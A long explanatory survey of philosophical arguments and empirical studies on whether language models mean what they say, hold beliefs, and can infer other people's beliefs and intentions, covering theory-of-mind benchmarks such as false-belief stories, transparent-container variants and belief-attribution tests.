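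*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) describes a case that seems to challenge even this. In it, a community speaks English\*, which has the same syntax as English but wildly different meanings. If English\* texts also had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on English\* would end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English, so nothing in the model would reflect the difference in meaning.

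However, it would be hard for English\* to have the same word statistics as English. English\* speakers would have to write "she feared dogs, so she crossed the road" as often as English speakers do. If "feared" meant *loved* in English\*, "crossed the road" would have to mean something that dog lovers do, and the rest of the vocabulary would need similar changes. At most, the example shows that text leaves open what the whole pattern of words is about. A model could still learn where a particular writer fits into the pattern, for instance that the writer is more like those who "fear" dogs than those who "love" them.

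Bender and Koller's claim therefore holds only in a weaker form. If understanding A means recovering her whole intention, including the part about ropes, the octopus understands her only partly. It may infer that she is asking for help rather than boasting, without knowing what would help.

### Stochastic parrots

A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) focused more on the reader in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that people tend to see coherent meaning and intent in language whether or not it is there, and that if one side of an exchange has no meaning to convey, the other side's sense of having understood is an illusion. The title comes from the paper's description of a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" based on how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning".

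The point about readers is a good reason for caution, because text can seem to have an intention behind it when it has none. The description of the model, by contrast, is a claim about how trained networks work, and experiments can count against it. "Haphazardly" doesn't fit the network in Andreas's toy encyclopedia experiment, whose internal activity distinguished the types of author and affected which propositions it produced. Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that human thinking relies heavily on statistical learning, and nobody takes this as proof that people understand nothing.

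### Libraries and invented names

If there is no intention behind a model's output, it is puzzling that people can learn from reading it. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald develop an answer from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. Their version, "bibliotechnism", holds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that any meaning in their output comes from the people who wrote the training text. Similarly, a photocopied page from a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare even if the wind blew the page into the copier, because the copy has the right causal connection to what the biographer wrote.

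Models also produce sentences nobody has written before. To explain how these could inherit a meaning, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that swaps the names in a sentence for other names. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false and perhaps new, but it makes sense because the program took the name from other text and kept the original sentence's grammar. A program that picked single words at random would preserve no such structure, and any sentence it happened to produce would be like sand blown by the wind into the shape of writing. Language models are more like the name-swapping program, since they would produce gibberish if developers trained them on gibberish.

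Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe the person's life. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if nobody in the training data used it for him, the model can't have inherited that reference. On the standard theory, which comes from Kripke, whoever introduces a name must intend to use it for someone or something.

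Perhaps the intention belongs to someone else. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who rate outputs during post-training, the developers, the user and the reader, and find a difficulty with each:

- Models without human feedback could probably also invent names.
- A team might build the same model only to measure the probabilities of sentences, with no intention that its output should refer to anything.
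- A random process might happen to generate the prompt, in which case there would be no user.
- If a hearer's ability to learn from a sound gave it a meaning, a frog that croaked something like "rain" only on nights before rainy days would be speaking English.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that names invented by models are some evidence that the models have intentions, at least in the undemanding interpretationist sense. The evidence is only as strong as the intuition that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre. They have some sympathy for a bibliotechnist who accepts the rest of the theory but denies that the name refers to him.

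### Meaningless outputs and meaningful states

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that model outputs have even inherited meaning. In their main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they assume that is what she means. What she said still seems false, because she was talking about an animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that the speaker's intention determines which meaning her words have, even when hearers have good reason to choose another.

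They argue that a model has no intention that could settle what "bat" means in its output. Readers give the word an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. Doing so can still be useful, since someone who asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly may learn from the answer that bats can.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for denying that models have the necessary intentions. One is that a model represents "bat" with the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. But this is true only at the input. As Millière and Buckner explain, each layer of a transformer then updates the vector using the surrounding words, so the two kinds of bat can have quite different vectors in later layers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that training rewards only the prediction of tokens, which comes close to the redescription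 fallacy. They have a stronger case that an intention requires more than different vectors, since a model could have these for the two kinds of bat without intending to write about either.

Goldstein and Levinstein are mainly interested in a model's internal states. They compare its output to the speech of someone who sounds out French sentences without knowing French. It may be unclear whether this person's utterances mean anything, but the person obviously has beliefs. Similarly, a model's output could be meaningless even if its internal states represented the world.

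One reply is that there is good evidence that language models satisfy, to some degree, five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. The conditions are that internal states carry information, affect behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process such as evolution or training.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Using probes on the model's internal activity, researchers could identify whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Millière and Buckner report that when researchers changed this activity to flip a square, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Later work suggested that the model relies on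 many local rules, some of which conflict, instead of one compact method.

The board, which the model never sees, limits which moves are possible, somewhat as a writer's unseen beliefs shape a message. Othello-GPT therefore supports the general idea that a model can learn to represent something it never observes. But a list of moves is enough to work out the exact position, while the writer's beliefs may remain uncertain even after a long series of messages.

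Goldstein and Levinstein don't conclude that models have beliefs and desires, because these also require fairly stable dispositions to act, and they think the evidence for such dispositions is mixed. Coding agents, which are models with access to tools such as code editors, divide a task into steps, run tests and revise their plans. But users set the agents' goals, each session starts afresh, and a small change in a prompt's wording can alter a model's behaviour. One possible reply is that every conversation creates a separate agent with its own goals. Another is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the variation.

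### Many beliefs and one desire

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, takes an intermediate view. He follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's interpretationism, which judges attributions of beliefs and desires by how well they predict behaviour. Frankish asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, whether Balzac was in Rome that day and where the bride was. He then asked where Sally, whose favourite author is Balzac, should go if she wants to visit the town where her favourite author was married. ChatGPT answered as someone would who believed that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. Frankish thinks this justifies attributing the belief to ChatGPT, although in another trial it answered Paris.

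Under Dennett's method, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and Frankish sees no need that a model could satisfy by informing or warning anyone. The only desire he attributes to a model is to play what he calls the chat game, which means producing replies that are cooperative by human standards. He describes models as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt" ("conative" means relating to desire).

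If Frankish is right, models never mean anything in Grice's sense, because they don't want to affect a hearer. But to play the chat game well, they still have to respond to what people mean and want. ChatGPT's answer about Sally took account of her wish to visit the town. This is a very easy case, since Frankish stated her wish in the question, but it shows how a system could use information about someone's desires while having almost none of its own.

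Frankish's view fits the chatbots he was writing about better than it fits coding agents. When a test fails, assuming that a coding agent wants the test to pass predicts its next steps better than assuming that it wants to chat cooperatively. By Frankish's own predictive standard, this is a reason to attribute more desires to the agent. He could reply that the agent has no needs of its own and is only playing a more complicated game.

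### The debate in 2026

Millière and Buckner say the debate is far from settled, largely because people hold different theories of meaning and mind. Many who think models' outputs are meaningful appeal to Kripke's idea that a name refers through a chain of uses back to an original naming. For example, someone who has read only one thing about Peano, the false claim that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, can still refer to him. In 2024 Mandelkern and Linzen argued that a model's words could refer in the same way if the model counts as part of a linguistic community.

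Kripke also required each person in the chain to intend to use the name as the previous person did, and it isn't clear that models can have this intention. Koch argued in 2025 that a model's design serves the same purpose, because developers build it to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp dropped the requirement in the same year, arguing that mechanical repetition is enough. Piantadosi and Hill avoid the problem by arguing that a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts, which a model might learn from text. Millière and Buckner doubt that statistical relations between words are the right kind to give concepts their meaning.

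Philosophers disagree just as much about whether models have attitudes. Cappelen and Dever hold that people are right to describe models as answering questions, and that a system can't answer questions without having beliefs and intentions. David Chalmers proposes that researchers look for "generalized propositional attitudes", which would resemble beliefs and desires without sharing every feature of the human versions. Millière and Buckner don't take a side, but argue that progress will require clearer concepts, carefully controlled behavioural experiments and causal studies of what happens inside models.

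### Whether understanding minds requires having one

Most of these arguments concern what models themselves mean, believe or want. They include the library thesis, the problem of invented names, the argument about ersatz meaning and Frankish's chat game. Bender and Koller's argument directly challenges the idea that a model can infer what people intend. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also deny that models can interpret other people's intentions, but they offer little support beyond the familiar point that text gives no access to the things words refer to. Goldstein and Levinstein's case for internal representations supports the view that models can infer intentions, though few of their examples involve mental states.

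Detecting a state doesn't usually require being in it. For example, a doctor can diagnose measles without having it. But one theory of how people understand each other suggests that mental states might be an exception.

According to simulation theory, which Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman developed in the 1980s, people often use their own minds as models of other people's. Suppose Ana wants bread but believes the shop is shut. To predict what she will do, you imagine having the same desire and belief, see what you would decide, and expect her to do the same. You don't need to know any general laws about shoppers. If this is the only way to understand people, a system without desires can't understand them, and a system without a body or feelings can't discover how disappointed Ana will be by imagining itself in her place.

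Goldman cited an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about two travellers who reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Nearly everyone said that the second man would be more upset. Goldman thought it unlikely that people have a theory about missed flights, and more likely that they imagine themselves in each man's position.

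The rival view, theory-theory, is that people apply general knowledge of how beliefs, desires and actions are related, most of which they couldn't put into words. Two of its defenders, Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, pointed to cases where people predict others badly. For example, shoppers choosing between identical pairs of stockings tend to take the pair on the right, but hardly anyone expects this. If people made predictions by simulating the choice in their own minds, which presumably have the same bias, they should predict it correctly. Simulation theorists reply that imagining the stockings may not trigger the bias. Many researchers now think people use both methods.

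A model could learn a theory of this kind from text. Novels, advice columns and court reports often explain what people did by what they thought and wanted. Many travellers have written about how frustrating it is to miss a plane by minutes, and a model could learn that pattern without having felt the frustration. Even if people rely heavily on simulation, that doesn't mean a model must.

Durt, Froese and Fuchs defend a version of this reply in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, although they deny that models understand anything. They hold that people's experience is bound up with their use of language and leaves patterns in what they write. A model can learn and recombine these patterns without reproducing the mental life behind them. They gave GPT-3 a question from a survey about the Covid pandemic, which asked whether the respondent had had any strange or unfamiliar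 experiences. It produced a believable answer, about anxiety and intrusive thoughts, that no respondent had written. Durt and colleagues add that text captures only part of how people use language, and does so imperfectly.

People who lack a particular feeling offer a rough comparison with language models. In *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (2006), Danziger, Prkachin and Willer tested twelve people born unable to feel pain. The participants judged pain from facial expressions about as well as anyone else, but when they rated painful situations from verbal descriptions, their ratings were lower and more variable than other people's. So they had learned a good deal about a feeling they never had, but did worse with only a description, which is often all a language model has. If the comparison holds, models should be better at predicting reactions that people often describe, such as annoyance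 at a missed flight, than reactions that depend on bodily feelings people rarely write about.

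## Tests of belief inference in stories

To test whether language models can infer beliefs, researchers usually give them short stories in which a character doesn't know something the reader knows. The writer decides what each character sees and hears, so most questions about the characters' beliefs have a clear right answer.

### One story and its controls

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983 to study when children come to understand other people's beliefs. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used a version about wine. David and Marta buy some for a party, and David puts it in the garage. While he is out getting snacks, Marta moves it to the fridge. David comes home and wants to put out the wine. The text then stops partway through a sentence, "David thinks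 the wine is in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities that a model gives to the two possible endings:

score = log [P("garage") / P("fridge")]

A positive score is correct here, because David didn't see Marta move the wine.

A model might favour "garage" for a reason unrelated to David, such as the order in which the story mentions the two places. Each story therefore comes in 16 versions. In half of them, David watches Marta move the wine before he goes out, so the right answer is "fridge". Half of the versions end without mentioning David's thoughts, as in "David goes to get the wine from the". The versions also vary which place the story mentions first and which last. A model that always chose the wine's original location would score 50%, because it would get every false-belief version right and every true-belief version wrong.

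Rivière and colleagues added questions about the facts of the story, such as where the wine was at the end and who put it in each place. They also asked where Marta thinks the wine is. She moved it there herself, so the correct answer is always the fridge.

### Early successes and small alterations

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski released a paper suggesting that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously in language models. For the version published in 2024, a research assistant who did not know the study's hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, as Keller and Eisenmann recount in their survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

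*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) quotes one of Kosinski's stories. A container in a freezer is full of ice cream, but its label reads "jam". Anna, who has never seen the container before, reads the label and is delighted. The test question is whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The correct answer is jam, because Anna must believe that the container holds jam, and her delight shows that she likes what she believes is inside. Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved tasks like this 90% of the time.

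In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on a larger set of established tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and outperformed them on irony and other non-literal remarks. Critics replied that the model's training data probably included many of these tests. When Zhuang Chen and colleagues wrote a set of tests from scratch, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on every task.

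In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes that should reverse the answer. For example, if the container is transparent, Anna can see the ice cream, so her delight suggests that she loves ice cream. GPT-3.5 still gave the answer on the label a probability of 95%. Natalie Shapira and colleagues then tested the transparent container more systematically and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the models were following the label even though Anna could see what was inside.

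Ullman argued that researchers should be sceptical by default and that "outlying failure cases should outweigh average success rates". A person who understands beliefs shouldn't lose that understanding when a box becomes transparent. But this standard would also count against people. According to Pi and colleagues, Strachan's human participants also did relatively poorly with transparent containers, and nobody would conclude that they lack a theory of mind.

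### Why transparent containers caused errors

Pi and colleagues investigated these errors by adding one missing piece of information at a time. They used 14 stories and collected 20 answers to each from each model:

| Wording of the story | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| … and anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
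| … and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| … and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| … and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |

The last two wordings are controls. They are about as long as the successful one and also mention Anna's mental state, but they helped GPT-4 much less. The improvement to 90% therefore came mainly from stating that Anna recognised the contents.

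Keller and Eisenmann cite this experiment as evidence that many of the errors come from gaps in world knowledge rather than a failure to represent beliefs. They suggest that a model trained only on language has never seen a transparent bag, so it has trouble inferring that someone looking at one will see what is inside.

The original results support only part of this. Explaining that anyone could see inside the container made no difference, so a poor grasp of the word "transparent" can't be the main problem. Adding that Anna looked, and then that she recognised what she saw, did help. Keller and Eisenmann leave out that Pi and colleagues describe such inferences as "arguably crucial parts of a Theory of Mind". Working out what people know from what they can see is a large part of understanding their beliefs.

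The experiment shows that GPT-4 could use information about what Anna knew when the story included it. The altered stories were no closer to Kosinski's originals than Ullman's had been, so resemblance to familiar examples doesn't explain the improvement. But the added sentence also made the task much easier, because GPT-4 was told that Anna recognised the ice cream and only had to connect this with her delight.

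### How much language exposure explains

The wine story is one of twelve that Sean Trott and colleagues wrote in 2023. Psychologists disagree about how far children learn to understand minds from hearing people talk, and testing a language model is one way to see how much can be learned from language alone. The 2023 study compared people with one GPT-3 model, which its developer has since withdrawn. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Trott, Taylor and colleagues repeated the comparison with 41 models whose weights are public.

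The 613 human participants each read one story, and 82.7% of their answers were right. The models averaged 56.4%. The best, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), reached 74.5%, about the same as GPT-3 had. Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the object move. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

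Trott and colleagues also tested whether patterns in language could fully account for people's answers. They predicted those answers from the probabilities each model gave to "garage" and "fridge". If language patterns were enough, adding whether David saw the wine move would not improve the predictions, but it did for all 41 models. These models had also been trained on far more text than anyone encounters in a lifetime, so people probably rely on something besides exposure to language.

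The result doesn't set a limit on what models can learn from text. The largest models in the main comparison had about 32 billion parameters, and the researchers left out the strongest commercial systems because their developers disclose too little about the training.

Language exposure could account for one smaller effect. Both people and models chose the original location more often after "David thinks" than after "David goes to get", and the size of the effect in people was near the middle of the models' range. This is possibly because speakers often use "thinks" when they doubt what someone believes, since they could say "knows" if they were sure the person was right. A model could learn this association without working out what David saw.

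### What models learn first

Rivière and colleagues used the same stories to test when the ability appears during training, comparing saved copies of OLMo 2 and Pythia models from different points in pretraining. The Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens, stayed near chance at every size up to 12 billion parameters. The smallest OLMo 2 model also stayed near chance, although it was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and they did so late in pretraining. The ability seems to require both a large enough model and a great deal of training text.

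These are the 13-billion-parameter model's scores, averaged over pretraining:

| | "David thinks the wine is in the" | "David goes to get the wine from the" |
|---|---|---|
| David did not see the move | 67.5% | 29.5% |
| David saw the move | 50.3% | 78.1% |

The model's accuracy averages only 59% across the two versions with "thinks" and 54% across the two without it, so the 67.5% is weaker evidence that it can attribute false beliefs than it looks on its own. On average, the wording at the end affected the model's answers more than what David had seen did. Rivière and colleagues report that this sensitivity to wording appeared quite late in the main pretraining stage. By the end of that stage, accuracy in the false-belief stories without "thinks" had risen to slightly above chance, and post-training raised it further. Accuracy in the true-belief stories with "thinks" dropped suddenly late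 in pretraining and did not recover.

The questions about facts gave mixed results. The model learned to report where the wine was at the start and end of the story before it learned to predict where David would look, as one would expect if belief inference builds on an understanding of events. But when asked who had put the wine in its first location, the model tended to name Marta instead of David. It also tended to complete "Marta thinks the wine is in the" with "garage", although she had just moved it to the fridge. This error was more pronounced in stories where David had a false belief.

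A person who understood the story would not make this combination of errors, since David's belief is false because Marta moved the wine without his knowledge. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned several overlapping sensitivities instead of a single ability to track beliefs. It may have detected that the story contained a false belief without reliably linking that belief to David.

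### What reasoning training changed

More recent models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to make those steps more useful. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude with its reasoning turned on and off. In 2023, most language models had scored below children aged seven to ten on similar tests. The newer models answered almost every ordinary false-belief question correctly, including second-order questions about what one character believes another believes. Only Grok 3 mini made a mistake, on a second-order story.

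The researchers also wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, in case the originals were in the models' training data. In five of the alterations:

- a see-through shoebox contains toys but has a label that reads "nike shoes",
- a driver can't read the road sign he is looking at,
- a trusted friend warns the character that the label is wrong,
- the character filled and labelled the box himself, or
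- somebody phones the character to say that the object is about to move.

In the other two alterations, an object moves while a character is away but is in plain view when he returns. The researchers gave full marks for a correct answer with correct reasoning and half marks for a near miss:

| Model | Five alterations | Two alterations with the object in plain view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 100% | 0% |
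| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% |
| Grok 3 mini | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 25% |
| Claude, reasoning off | 70% | 0% |

Newer models avoid most of the failures that Ullman found in GPT-3.5. Claude with reasoning, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 all got full marks on the see-through shoebox, a type of story that GPT-4 had got right about a fifth of the time. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so current models may do better still.

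In one story that the models got wrong, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase and leaves too. Adu comes back into the room, and the question is where he will look for the flower. The intended answer is the suitcase, because he can see the flower there as soon as he walks in. Claude answered that he would look on the chest, and in its reasoning it called the story "a classic false belief task". De Haan and colleagues think that a model has to picture the scene to notice how the story differs from that task.

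However, the story also states that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and some people might take the question to be about where he expects to find the flower. The researchers did not give the stories to people, so it isn't clear how many would choose the suitcase.

There is better evidence that reasoning models attribute false beliefs too readily. De Haan and colleagues reprint results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a set of reworded object-moving stories. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, was right on 38.5% of the false-belief questions and 80.5% of the true-belief questions. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview got every false-belief question right but only 36% of the true-belief ones. A test containing only false beliefs would have shown only the improvement. As reasoning effort increased, o1's true-belief score rose from 37% to 49%, while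 o3-mini's fell from 65.5% to 28.5%.

De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning training mostly makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. With reasoning turned off, Claude answered that Jake now believes the box contains shoes, then corrected itself when the researchers asked why. The correction fits their conclusion, but they tested only a few stories, and Claude has still had the training even when its reasoning is turned off.

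### Stating a belief and acting on it

A model may correctly report what someone believes and still fail to use that information. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone off. A model could correctly answer that she doesn't know the milk is off, then wrongly predict that she will put it back. In *SimpleToM* (2024), Yuling Gu and colleagues tested models on similar short everyday stories. They found a "jarring gap" between leading models' ability to infer what characters knew and their ability to use it to predict or judge behaviour.

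Matthew Riemer and colleagues made a related criticism in a 2024 paper, arguing that theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" for language models. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to track or predict other agents' mental states and behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to act sensibly on those predictions. The distinction matters for whether models represent beliefs at all, because on the account of representation that Millière and Buckner describe, a system must use the information it carries. A model that can only answer direct questions about a belief makes very limited use of that information.

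Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) compared the two abilities directly in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. In their task, a model has to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. Suppose the goal is for Olivia to be in the cafeteria, believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. One solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. If the model moved the laptop before Olivia left, she would see it go and would not believe it was still in the break room.

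The researchers built 600 tasks from 120 goals and five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception. For each task they also wrote a story in which the goal had already come about, and asked the models questions about what each character believed and where everything was. A model passed only if it answered all the questions about a story correctly. These are the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief:

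| | All questions answered correctly | Goal achieved by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| People | not tested | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions but achieved fewer than half as many goals as GPT-5, so ranking the models by their answers would have been misleading. In GPT-5, the gap between stating beliefs and using them had disappeared. It achieved the goal in 74 tasks where it got at least one question wrong. Slater and colleagues couldn't explain this, but they suggest that training models to act as agents may make a task easier for them when it involves acting.

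The comparison with people is less reliable. The 40 participants were paid online workers who had passed two practice tasks, and they dragged characters around a screen while the models used text commands. The researchers had switched to the visual version because people did unexpectedly badly with text. People's success also varied less between settings than the more capable models' did. A model that fully understood how beliefs form should do equally well whether a story is set in a hospital or at a wedding.

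The characters in these tasks had no goals of their own and went wherever they were told. The model also didn't have to work out which beliefs would be useful to create. The tasks mainly test planning around what people can see, which requires the kind of inference GPT-4 failed to make about transparent containers.

### Choosing without communicating

In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues used a game in which two copies of a model each have to choose the same word without communicating. A good strategy is to look for a Schelling point, an option that stands out to both players. Each player has a profession. If one is a tailor and the other a surgeon, for example, the words might be "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on what the players know about each other:

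- If both know each other's professions, they should choose "stitches", which is related to both.
- If only the tailor knows the other player's profession, both should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, and the tailor can anticipate this.
- If neither knows the other's profession, they should choose "bicycle", the only word unrelated to either.

The researchers ran 1,260 games with 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly every game in which at least one player knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most of the other models succeeded in about 20% to 30% of games. If the players chose at random, both would pick the expected word in one game in sixteen. The most common problem was that the better-informed player failed to allow for the other's ignorance.

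When neither player knew the other's profession, most models failed almost completely. When prompted to think about what the other player knew, they succeeded in 10% to 30% of games. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had difficulty without this instruction. In the written reasoning from failed games, models often wrongly claimed that the other player knew something, or chose a word related to their own profession. In many other failed games, they described both players' knowledge correctly but still did not coordinate, which is the gap that Riemer and colleagues had described.

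Gemini 3.1 Pro's results call for some caution because it had generated the scenarios, so its own word associations helped determine which words counted as related. It was also the only large frontier model in the comparison, and most of the others were much smaller. Rocca and colleagues had no human results. Two people who knew nothing about each other might also fail to settle on "bicycle", which would make the models' failures less revealing.

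### Matching people's choices

A language model could give the same answers as people but arrive at them differently. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tried to compare the strategies people and language models use. In the study, 251 people and 2,099 runs of language models played repeated games, and the researchers fitted mathematical models of decision-making to the sequences of choices. The strategies in these mathematical models ranged from repeating whatever had worked to anticipating how an opponent would react to one's own moves.

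In one game, the player is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The player scores more by working when the employer inspects and by shirking otherwise. The employer was a program designed to adapt to what the player expected. People averaged 0.545 points per round and GPT-5 averaged 0.533, which was not a significant difference. DeepSeek averaged 0.359 because it shirked in almost every round, which made it easy to exploit.

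Asking models to predict the employer's move before choosing their own raised the scores of all three models tested with this prompt. GPT-4.1's average rose from 0.371 to 0.556, about the same as the human average. Thinking about the opponent may have helped GPT-4.1, which predicted the employer's moves better than chance, but Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored higher with the prompt even though its predictions were worse than chance. Part of the benefit may have come from changing moves more often, since groups that switched more also tended to score higher. A prompt can therefore improve a model's results in a social task without making it better at predicting its opponent's moves.

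The other game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs that reasoned about the player to different depths. GPT-5 earned more than people against all three and did best against the most sophisticated, while people did slightly worse as the programs became more sophisticated. People's choices best fitted a mathematical model in which players keep revising their estimate of how deeply the opponent is reasoning. A different model scored best for GPT-5, but only because the researchers penalised more complicated models. Without the penalty, the two models fitted GPT-5's choices equally well, so the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5 used the same strategy as people.

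It is also unclear how much either game required players to think about minds. The human participants were told they were playing against another person, but every opponent was a program following fixed rules. A player good at spotting patterns could have learned to beat such a program without attributing any beliefs to it.

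## Tests of reported attitudes and speaker meaning

In the false-belief stories, a reader has to infer what a character believes from what the character saw. Writers also report beliefs directly, with verbs such as "know", "believe" and "doubt", and often only hint at what they mean.

### What "knows" and "believes" imply

"Ana knows that the shop is shut" implies that the shop is shut, whereas "Ana believes that the shop is shut" does not. Linguists call verbs like "know", "realise" and "regret" factive, and verbs like "believe", "think" and "say" non-factive. A competent reader should draw these conclusions:

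| Sentence | Is the shop shut? | Does Ana believe it is shut? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana knows that the shop is shut | yes | yes |
| Ana doesn't know that the shop is shut | yes | no |
| Ana believes that the shop is shut | can't tell | yes |
| Ana doesn't believe that the shop is shut | can't tell | no |

In the second row, someone who says "Ana doesn't know that the shop is shut" still takes it for granted that the shop is shut, even though negating a sentence usually removes what it implies. Linguists call this background assumption a presupposition. "If Ana knows that the shop is shut, she'll stay at home" has the same presupposition, but "If the shop is shut, Ana knows that it is" does not. According to *Let's CONFER* (2025), which presents a dataset of such sentences, there is no comprehensive theory of these cases, which makes it harder to write tests that cover them all.

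Readers also infer more than a sentence strictly implies. If a friend says that Ana thinks the shop is shut, you will probably take that as some evidence that it is. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment in which Ross and Pavlick tested 137 verbs and found that people, like the older language model BERT, tended to treat whatever followed the verb as true. A model that infers too much from "said" may therefore be making the same mistake that people make.

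*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily 18 models with up to 30 billion parameters accepted false claims worded in different ways. After reading "My brother believes the capital of France is London", for example, a model had to answer whether the capital was Paris and whether it was London. Reports of belief were among the least persuasive wordings, and reminders such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most persuasive. "Remember" is factive, meaning that it presupposes the claim is true, while "believe" is not, so a reader who understood the difference would respond in roughly the same way. But a reminder is also an instruction, and the models may simply have followed it.

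Models seem to be worse at judging where a report comes from. In Turkish, a verb's ending can show whether the speaker witnessed an event or only heard about it. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites a 2026 study by Karakaş and Şimşek that tested people and language models on a task with these endings. The credibility of the source consistently affected people's answers, but its effect on the models' answers was unstable and often went in the wrong direction.

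### Acknowledging a false belief

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) introduced a test called KaBLE in *Belief in the Machine*. Its 13,000 questions apply 13 tasks to 1,000 statements, half true and half false. In one task, the model must judge whether a statement is true. In another, the user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", and the right answer is yes whether or not X is true. Other tasks cover the beliefs of a third person, such as Mary.

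The version that the team published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 covers 24 models. A press release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), compares the models that came out before GPT-4o, in May 2024, with GPT-4o and later ones:

| | Before GPT-4o | GPT-4o and later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in checking true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
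| Accuracy in checking false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop when the user's belief is false | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop when a third person's belief is false | 15.5% | 1.6% |

Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that newer models correctly acknowledged 95% of false beliefs stated in the third person but only 62.6% of those stated in the first person.

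Newer models have more trouble with "I believe" than with "Mary believes". The verb means the same thing in both, so a model that didn't understand it should do badly with both. The trouble must therefore have something to do with the user. Nature Asia reports that models tended to correct the user's mistake instead of acknowledging the belief.

There may be a sensible reason for this. People rarely ask whether they hold a belief they have just stated, so someone who heard "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" might suspect that the speaker really wanted to know whether X was true. "Does Mary believe that X?" is a much more natural question and doesn't invite this interpretation.

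### Misreading the belief or checking the fact

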